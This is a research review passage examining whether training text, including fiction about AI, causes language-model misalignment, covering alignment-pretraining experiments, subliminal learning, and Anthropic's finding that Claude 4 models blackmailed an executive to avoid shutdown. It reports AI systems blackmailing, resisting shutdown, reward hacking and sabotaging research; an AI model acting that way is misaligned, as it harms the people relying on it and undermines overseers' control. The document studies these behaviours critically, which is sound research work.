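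Many researchers can't afford even three runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran each experiment once because of the cost. To estimate the noise, it took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times on different text. The average test score varied by only 0.1 points. This is reassuring for the average scores, but the three models shared the first 90% of training, so the check can't detect differences that arise earlier. It also doesn't measure how much a disposition would vary.

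### Small models and large removals

Training ten models with 1.5 billion parameters each, five with a change to the data and five without it, would take about 1,200 GPU-days if each run used as much compute as Bordt and Pawelczyk's. Models of this size are far smaller than commercial assistants. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on proportionally more text, would take several weeks on 128 GPUs.

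Smaller models take less compute to train, but the effect may not appear in them. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, a model with 179 million parameters learned to respond to the trigger phrase, but only models with at least 546 million learned to solve the mathematics problems.

Choosing how much text to change is also hard when studying dispositions. A small edit may have no detectable effect if the disposition comes from text throughout the corpus. A large removal is more likely to change the behaviour, but *Rewriting History* warns that such a removal also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

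Replacing training documents can change a model's behavior even if those documents don't contain the trait being studied. Researchers can measure some of this side effect by replacing similar documents that lack the trait. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of conversations, and replacing the forum threads that contain flattery lowers this to 22%. Replacing the same number of similar threads without flattery lowers it to 27%. Then 3 of the 8 points probably come from losing forum threads of any kind, and about 5 from losing the flattery. This control requires another set of training runs, and the two groups of threads must differ only in flattery.

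## Does text about AI make models misbehave? A disposition tested by experiment

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on one disposition, the tendency to act like the AIs described in the training data. Novels, films and research papers describe AIs that deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. A model trained on these descriptions and then told that it is an AI might predict that an AI would do these things, and so do them itself.

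In March 2025, Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that text warning of misaligned AI could help to produce it, an effect he calls self-fulfilling. A misaligned AI is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic has given a similar explanation for blackmail by its models in tests. But Turner still calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

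Some of the early evidence was weak. Turner cited the Hal scene that ranked first in Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, pointed out that the second-ranked passage, about a man in the desert, has no AI in it. A model could learn about self-preservation from stories about people.

An experiment at Anthropic gave better evidence. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes how researchers trained Claude on one of two sets of invented documents. One set said Claude often reward-hacks, meaning that it gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, and the other said it never does this. The model trained on the first set reward-hacked more, but further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. Fine-tuning on documents also probably makes them far more prominent than they would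 be in the middle of a pretraining corpus. Turner wanted to know whether the effect would remain if developers scattered such text at random through the pretraining data.

### What a count could show

The best available count comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who went on to run that experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, their filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of DCLM, a public web corpus.

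That figure is too high because they designed the filter to miss as little as possible. It flags any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any document that combines a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". The list of negative words includes "goals", so the filter would presumably flag a report on a robot football match.

A more precise count of text about AI wouldn't test the hypothesis either, because there would still be no model trained on little of it to compare against. Resemblance between the open and hidden corpora isn't the problem, since text about AI is surely common in both.

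### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues created the missing comparison by training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model went through 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main versions differed in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model was trained on the corpus as it was.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed every flagged document and replaced it with another document drawn at random from the rest of the corpus.
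- For a third model, they added synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave, amounting to about 1% of the tokens.
- For a fourth, they added the same amount of text about AIs that face similar temptations and behave well.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt tells the model being tested that it is an AI and asks it to choose.

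The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts, and generated the synthetic documents from these, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
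|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% |

The alignment text had a very large effect, and the effect was almost as large on the textbook questions. The effect of the misalignment text is much less convincing. Random guessing would give 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model had become worse at telling the options apart, and there was no rise on the textbook questions.

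### The direction changes after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on about 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also trained versions in which the synthetic text appeared only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. These are the results for the article questions, with no system prompt (a standing instruction about how to behave) for the post-trained models:

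| Text added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | | 45% | 35% |
| None (filtered) | | 31% | 31% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misalignment | Final billion tokens only | 74% | 46% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Alignment | Final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% |

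The model trained on misalignment text throughout was slightly more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training, but 8 points less misaligned afterwards. Measuring only the base models would therefore have given the wrong direction for the effect on the finished assistant.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to correct, as other researchers have found with toxic text. That may be right, but this model's rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misalignment text stayed the same, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the drop. With only one such model, the reversal could also be a quirk of that run.

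The late additions are easier to interpret because the models that received extra text only in midtraining started from the same pretrained weights as the unfiltered model. They differ from it by about 500 million tokens of midtraining text and little else. Adding misalignment text in midtraining raised the rate of misaligned choices by 22 points in the base model and 10 points in the finished model. On the textbook questions, the increases were 20 and 9 points. Rates of 67% and 74% are also well above 50%, so guessing can't explain them. This is the study's best evidence that text about misbehaving AIs can make a model choose worse actions, and it applies to concentrated synthetic text added late in training.

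The findings also changed as the project went on. In the December 2025 preview of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers added misalignment text only in midtraining, and the finished model was more misaligned than the unfiltered one (60% against 46%). The preview also reported that a little more training on harmless quiz and coding questions undid much of the benefit of post-training. When the researchers repeated the test with about six times as much of this extra training, the benefit remained.

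### How much is due to natural text about AI?

The hypothesis is about text already in ordinary corpora, so only the comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models tests it. The gap between the two was 14 points in the base models. After post-training, it was 4 points with no system prompt and 10 points with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

Several things besides stories of misaligned AI could have produced this gap. The filter removed much else, including articles on software, biology and the military, and the replacement text could also have affected the result. Tice and colleagues didn't train a control model with a similar amount of unrelated text removed. They also removed favourable and neutral text about AI, so the filtered model may have learned little about what people expect from an AI and picked the action that sounded nicer.

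A personality test supports this suspicion. The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model understood the role of an AI poorly and so answered closer to chance. If so, the same poor understanding could also explain why it looked better on another test.

The two models also come from different projects. To save money, the researchers took the unfiltered model's pretrained weights from an earlier study with similar settings and trained the filtered model themselves. The unfiltered model favoured whichever option came first most strongly. This bias probably matters little, because every question appeared in both orders. If the model picked the first option 60% of the time, about a fifth of its answers would not depend on the content, and correcting for them would lower its score from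 45% to about 43%, still far above 31%.

### One run per condition

Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues ran each condition once. Their error bars show how much a model's answers vary across eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders), not how much a second training run would differ.

In reply, the researchers cite PolyPythias and other evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. But the stability in PolyPythias was mostly in average accuracy and didn't extend to gender bias, which is closer to misalignment than accuracy is.

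This doesn't matter much for the alignment text. The researchers trained six base models with that text, adding it at three stages to both filtered and unfiltered data. All six chose the misaligned action on at most 9% of article questions, while every model trained without the text did so on at least 31%. Some of the six share pretrained weights, but a difference this large and consistent isn't luck. The 6-point effect of misalignment text added throughout training could easily be luck, and so could the 4-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models after post-training.

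### Did the documents teach the test?

The synthetic documents describe AIs in nearly the same situations as the questions from articles. A commenter on the preview guessed that this closeness explained much of the effect. The researchers' main answer is the textbook questions, and it is a good answer, because alignment text lowered the misaligned choices there from 40% to 6% without any matching documents. Still, the textbook questions aren't very different from the article questions, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-choice format and about many of the same risks.

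Tice and colleagues also tried text that was less similar to the test. They added friendly AI characters to old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. They included about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining, but the stories had far less effect than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest this is either because the targeted documents resemble the test or because most of the words in fiction are about things other than how an AI behaves. Either explanation would count against the popular version of the hypothesis, in which models learn to misbehave from science fiction, because a film synopsis about a murderous computer is much more like those novels than like a short article on why an AI chose to deceive its monitors.

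### Choosing an answer and taking an action

When a base model picks an option after "You are an artificial intelligence", it may be predicting what an AI in such a document would do, which is how Tice and colleagues describe their measure. Prediction and disposition are hard to separate in a base model, but the difference matters for a finished assistant, which could predict that fictional AIs will lie and still be honest itself.

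The researchers checked their questions on GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the questions have clear answers, but a model's score can depend almost entirely on which character it is asked to play.

A second check is more persuasive. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned choices rose substantially, so the questions do pick up some misbehaviour that shows in open conversation. The model trained on alignment text also became broadly misaligned after this fine-tuning, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection.

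The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, a model of similar size trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, about as often as the models trained with alignment text did after post-training. Its developers presumably didn't remove ordinary text about AI, so such text doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate of misaligned choices, and other parts of training can matter just as much.

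### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's alignment documents, another on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and question answering, but left out safety training, which might have interfered with the effect.

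On Tice's own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. The order didn't hold on tests less like those questions. In conversations, the two models trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. The model trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the one trained on alignment documents did better on a blackmail scenario. When the three models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

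OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs might make alignment more salient to a model. This would count against the self-fulfilling hypothesis, which predicts that the two sets have opposite effects. The negative result comes from adding one amount of one dataset late in training, so it leaves open whether text spread through pretraining has more lasting effects. But it suggests that Tice's two-choice scores are poor predictors of how a more capable model acts.

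*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can easily override what a model learns from documents. The researchers tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on choosing crews for trading ships. They first midtrained the models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in testing, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on the charter documents, and took the profitable option 92% of the time after midtraining on the profit documents.

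These strong effects were fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model midtrained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking the model what it values would not have revealed the change, which is a reason to be careful with questions like Tice's.

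AI Futures Project had already argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining for a model's behavior, and expected post-training's share of computing power to grow. Geodesic Research, the lab behind Tice's study, now partly agrees. It says that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and hopes that pretraining can give models a better starting point for that training.

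AI Futures Project cites Claude's concern for animals as evidence that post-training dominates, because that concern seems to match its developer's values better than those of the average person writing online. This may not be a good example, since some base models favour animals before any post-training.

### Which features of a text change a model's stance

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, gave two base models 50 questions about animals, each with one answer that favoured animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Both models assigned a higher probability to the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions.

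The main experiment tested how the wording of a text affects this preference. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 pairs for each of ten features. The passages in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one feature, such as whether freeing a trapped animal is called a "moral duty" or a "protocol". For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it, using five seeds for each. They fine-tuned 200 models in all.

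Each model's score was the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.77 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.59 for Mistral 7B. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
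| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Set in the present, not the past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

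With ten comparisons per model, a significance threshold of 0.005 is safer than the usual 0.05. All nine significant effects on Llama meet it, but only about three of the six on Mistral do.

These results make it hard to explain a model's stance by counting pages on a topic. A search for pages about animals would count the hedged and confident versions of a passage alike, but they affected the models differently. Whether training appears to raise or lower a score also depends on the comparison. Llama scored higher after training on the confident passages (0.69) than on the tentative ones (0.50), but lower than it did with no extra training.

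Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it. They had to abandon an earlier test, which measured how well the models predicted text about animal welfare, because the models had learned vocabulary rather than a stance. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects in that test, but the effects nearly disappeared once both passages in a pair contained the same words about animals. The final test avoids this problem by using nearly the same vocabulary in both answers to a question.

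Sentence structure may still be a confounder. The answers that favour animals are slightly more declarative, and the alternatives contain more concessions. Fine-tuning on confident sentences might make a model prefer confident answers on any subject. Some of the passages fit this explanation better than the researchers' own. One of the evaluative passages praises a crew member's quick work, and one of the passages expressing certainty says sensors have confirmed an animal's location. Neither takes a position on how people should treat animals. Brazilek and Dunn suggest balancing the sentence structure of the answers in future work, which would help separate the two explanations.

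## From a small open model to a finished closed one

Brazilek and Dunn's two models responded so differently to the same passages that a test of one would have been a poor guide to the other. A closed assistant differs even more from a small open model. It is much larger, was trained on a different mixture of text with different settings and seeds, and has been through extensive post-training. Any of these differences can shrink, remove or reverse an effect.

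### Do small models rank training data correctly?

Developers face a version of this problem when they choose training data. They train small models on several candidate corpora, then train the large model on the corpus that gave the best results. This works only if the corpora rank the same way at the larger size.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test, training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the one that gave better average test scores at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the 60 or so errors are probably near-ties, since scores for some corpora varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Rankings on a set of easy science questions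 could be predicted reliably with very little compute, while those on a test of social common sense were hard to predict at any size.

Other rankings have also held from small models to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used proxy models as small as 125 million parameters to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model, and the selected text always beat a random selection. *MetaCurate* (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to choose coding examples, then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on them. The larger model solved 74.3% of a set of software problems, compared with 73.3% when trained on the best of the simpler selections. This margin is small, since repeated evaluations of one model differ by about half a point.

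Rankings can also flip without any change in size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), a small GPT-2 model did better on the original. At a slightly higher rate, it did better on the deduplicated version. A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If *η* is the learning rate, the improvement is roughly

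*aη* − *bη*²,

where *a* measures how well the training text matches the test text and *b* how sharply the loss curves. Suppose one corpus has *a* = 10 and *b* = 50, and another has *a* = 8 and *b* = 20 (invented numbers). At *η* = 0.01 the first corpus wins, by 0.095 to 0.078. At *η* = 0.1 the second wins, by 0.6 to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues train the small models with a tiny learning rate, so that the second term hardly matters. Across 23 corpora, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model's results and those of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. The method predicts which corpus will be best once a developer has tuned the settings for it. They tested it on prediction loss and benchmark scores, and nobody knows whether it would work for flattery.

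*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the clearest example of a data effect that reverses with model size. It compares models trained on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of the same text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. Anyone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that junk web pages do harm. Repetition is probably part of the reason for the reversal, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to reuse many times. A developer with plenty of fresh text might not see the same reversal.

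König and colleagues cite several reports that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only if the composition of the pretraining data stays the same.

A ranking that holds in both the small and the large model is still not enough for a causal explanation. If removing flattering text lowers flattery by 8 points in the small model and by 1 point in the large one, the two rankings can agree even though the text explains very little of the large model's flattery.

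### Tendencies that reverse

There is less evidence on dispositions, and it is less encouraging. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on mathematics problems with solutions in several formats, then applied reinforcement learning. A model with 150 million parameters ended up writing every solution as code. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data and therefore the same count of each format, came to favour ordinary language, although it had used that format least when reinforcement learning began.

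Post-training can reverse an effect too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding more text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made base models more toxic. But after steering away from toxicity, the models that had seen more toxic text were less toxic than the others, perhaps because they had a clearer internal representation of toxicity. The researchers steered the models with prompts and adjustments to their activations, which are mild interventions compared with the post-training of a commercial assistant. But Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal after real post-training.

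In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) measured survival more directly by pretraining models on nine data mixtures, fine-tuning them all on the same examples, and checking whether the differences between mixtures remained. Accuracy carried over somewhat better in models with 1 billion parameters than in models with 240 million. Confidence, the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, carried over less well in the larger models. On common-sense questions, the average correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning was 0.87 in the small models and 0.40 in the larger ones. Confidence is closer to a disposition than accuracy is, so this is a reason not to assume that larger models keep more of what pretraining gave them. The evidence is tentative because nine mixtures are few, and a single correlation of 0.40 from nine points has a 95% interval from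 about −0.36 to 0.84.

Random seeds add further uncertainty, which researchers who study behaviour seldom check. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of the origins of cognitive biases in language models, is an exception because it repeated each fine-tuning run with three seeds.

### One-word answers at each stage of training

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) followed a simple tendency through post-training. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", that each had many valid answers, and allowed one word in reply. The models often gave the same answer. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46% when the request was just to pick a word.

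Word frequency doesn't explain this. Of the answers given, the favourite was the most common word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th of 122 in frequency. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have made up 12% of answers on average, instead of 63%.

To see where the agreement comes from, Parikh tested open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Surprisal here measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of the 105 models, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1.

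| Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the favourite | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% | 14% |
| Preference training | 2.18 | 58% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 2% |

Fine-tuning appears to have created the agreement partly because base models are bad at answering questions. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that the base model gave to the most popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%, and fine-tuning didn't raise that figure. So pretraining seems to have supplied much of the preference, and fine-tuning made the model act on it. A researcher could trace the tendency to either pretraining or post-training, depending on which of the two measurements they used.

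"Serendipity", by contrast, appeared with fine-tuning and had nearly disappeared by the end of training. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and in some of these a made-up random-word tool returns it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never produced it in 50 tries at any stage. If its true rate after fine-tuning were 14%, as in the larger model, the chance of 50 misses would be about 1 in 2,000.

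The finished Olmo outputs "serendipity" 2% of the time, compared with 46% for the 105 models, so the open model doesn't reproduce the tendency it might be used to explain. Parikh describes the step from open checkpoints to commercial models as an analogy, and the trace through the training data as only correlational. He didn't retrain the model without the 395 examples.

### Why Claude 4 models chose blackmail

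In 2025, Anthropic tested language models in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. Models from other companies did much the same, with rates of 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

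In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a bad generalization from other parts of post-training, such as training for capabilities.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave.

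They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They are claiming that a tendency from pretraining survived in situations that post-training didn't cover.

In a scenario that offers the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude, and that the model expected other AIs to behave differently. The researchers report this result for sabotage but not for blackmail. Misbehaviour was also still fairly common under the name Claude.

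Another comes from training on documents. The researchers trained a base model on stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave), then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The stories were plainly fictional and weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. With a much larger set of positive stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

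The effect also survived further training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, and the versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others. This is unusually good evidence for the premise that such effects survive, because it comes from a commercial developer's own models and training methods.

They also use this experiment as evidence against the first two explanations. The version without the special documents behaved slightly better as training went on, which it shouldn't have done if post-training were the problem. But they used only training environments aimed at harmlessness and left out training for capabilities, which could have encouraged blackmail. The experiment is therefore evidence against the first explanation but barely tests the second. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for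 the public, hides this weakness by merging the two into a single hypothesis about post-training.

The evidence for gaps in the safety training is stronger. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Three million tokens of good advice to users with ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though the AI in those conversations faced no temptation itself.

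### A remedy doesn't identify the cause

These experiments show that documents about well-behaved AIs can change what a model does in quite different situations, but not that science fiction was the source of the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they report no experiment that removed such stories from the pretraining data.

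Suppose there are two possible sources. One is fiction about AIs that fight for survival. The other is ordinary writing about people who lose their jobs and have a hold over the boss. The first two rows of this table use Anthropic's figures and the last row is invented:

| | If fiction about AI was the source | If writing about people was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the added documents | 65% | 65% |
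| Model with the added documents | 19% | 19% |
| Model pretrained without fiction about AI | 25% | 65% |

Anthropic's results fill in the first two rows, which are the same in both columns, so they can't show which source the behaviour came from. The name test can't either, because a character called something other than Claude could take its behaviour from either source. The high rates for other companies' models don't settle it, because those models probably learned from both kinds of writing and faced the same scenario with no good way out.

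Matlin and colleagues point out that a successful change to the data doesn't establish that the explanation behind it was right. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, for example, documents about well-behaved AIs worked about equally well whether or not the researchers had first filtered out ordinary text about AI, which contains most of the supposed cause.

The effect of the documents is a little uncertain. In the first story experiment, the comparison model skipped the document stage, so some of the difference could come from extra training on documents of any kind. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what a story needs to work. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the method scales.

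Anthropic's explanation was stated with more certainty as it spread, partly because of Anthropic itself. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a social media post in which the company says "we believe" that "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil. The post omits the "most likely" of Anthropic's earlier statement and explains where the blackmail came from, while the earlier statement was about where Claude got its expectations of AIs. The Next Web's headline expresses no uncertainty, though the article concludes that the explanation is plausible and possibly incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) has a similarly firm headline, but the article quotes the original "most likely".

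### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who wanted to check Anthropic's explanation could at least search for stories about evil AIs. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contains no comparable text to search for. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "owl".

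Emergent misalignment also links training text to seemingly unrelated behaviour, but a reader can see the security holes or bad advice in that text. The training data here contains only numbers, so searching it for mentions of owls finds nothing.

For a while the effect looked like an artifact of the training setup. Many researchers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 1 has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with the standard system prompt of Qwen, an open model, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with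 the same prompt. With no system prompt it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% for a model that had not been fine-tuned.

Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about adapters. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all the weights, and 87% of the time when they trained a rank-1 adapter. But when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the effect weakened as the rank rose. Training all the weights also passed on the preference when there was far more data. So the same text can barely change a model or change it greatly, depending on settings that a developer of a closed model has no reason to publish.

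The effect is much weaker between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and compared each with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did and, in those cases, by how much it typically exceeded its own control.

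| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A likely reason is that the teacher's bias shifts its choice of numbers in ways that depend on its own internal structure. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), pushing a model's activations in the direction of a trait made it better at predicting biased text mainly when that text came from the same model. The same pattern appears with skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model's letter-counting accuracy rose 16.8 points after it trained on a better teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but a Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%,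 against 9.3% for its control.

Counting is of some use here. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect, and the OLMo models showed 5 to 36%. A statistic of the training data can therefore carry a preference for an animal, but nobody would know to count those numbers without already having both the biased teacher and an unbiased one to compare.

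This complicates using an open model to study a closed assistant. A company that fine-tunes a new assistant on text from another assistant built on the same base model creates the conditions in which traits pass most easily. An outsider who trained a different open model on exactly the same text might find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the text was harmless.

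## What secrecy about training data costs alignment research

A company can train its own base model on some text to find out whether that text passes a trait to its assistant. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, nor can they use most other methods of measuring the effects of training data.

| Method | Access needed | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in a stand-in corpus | Outputs | Yes |
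| Estimating the data mixture | Outputs or a published tokenizer | Yes, for broad categories |
| Extracting long passages | Outputs | Yes, unless an output filter blocks it |
| Comparing recall of books in and outside Books3 | Outputs | Yes |
| Membership inference | Outputs with probabilities | Often not, because many products hide the probabilities |
| Counting in the actual corpus | Outputs and corpus | No |
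| Influence scores for possible additions | Weights | No |
| Influence scores for the model's own training documents | Weights and corpus | No |
| Following a text through training | Checkpoints, corpus and data order | No |
| Fine-tuning on new text | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Only if the company offers the service |
| Removing text and training again | Corpus and ability to retrain | No |

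The methods available to outsiders mostly show what a hidden corpus contained. Fine-tuning can also show how text changes a model's behavior, but only for text added to a finished model. For example, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4o misaligned.

### Explanations that only the developer can test

As a result, most causal explanations of a closed model's dispositions come from its developer. One example is Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail by Claude 4 models. Testing it properly would require pretraining a model on Anthropic's corpus without the fiction about AI, which only Anthropic can do.

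Anthropic published enough detail for readers to see that this experiment was missing, which many companies would not have done. But a company decides which experiments to run and which to publish, and outsiders don't know what it left out. Blaming other people's writing is also more comfortable for a company than blaming its own post-training. The explanation may still be right, but these are reasons to want an independent check.

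A wrong explanation could waste a lot of other developers' effort. If they filtered fiction about AI out of their training data but the blackmail had another source, the filter wouldn't prevent it, and they might stop looking for that source.

### What companies disclose

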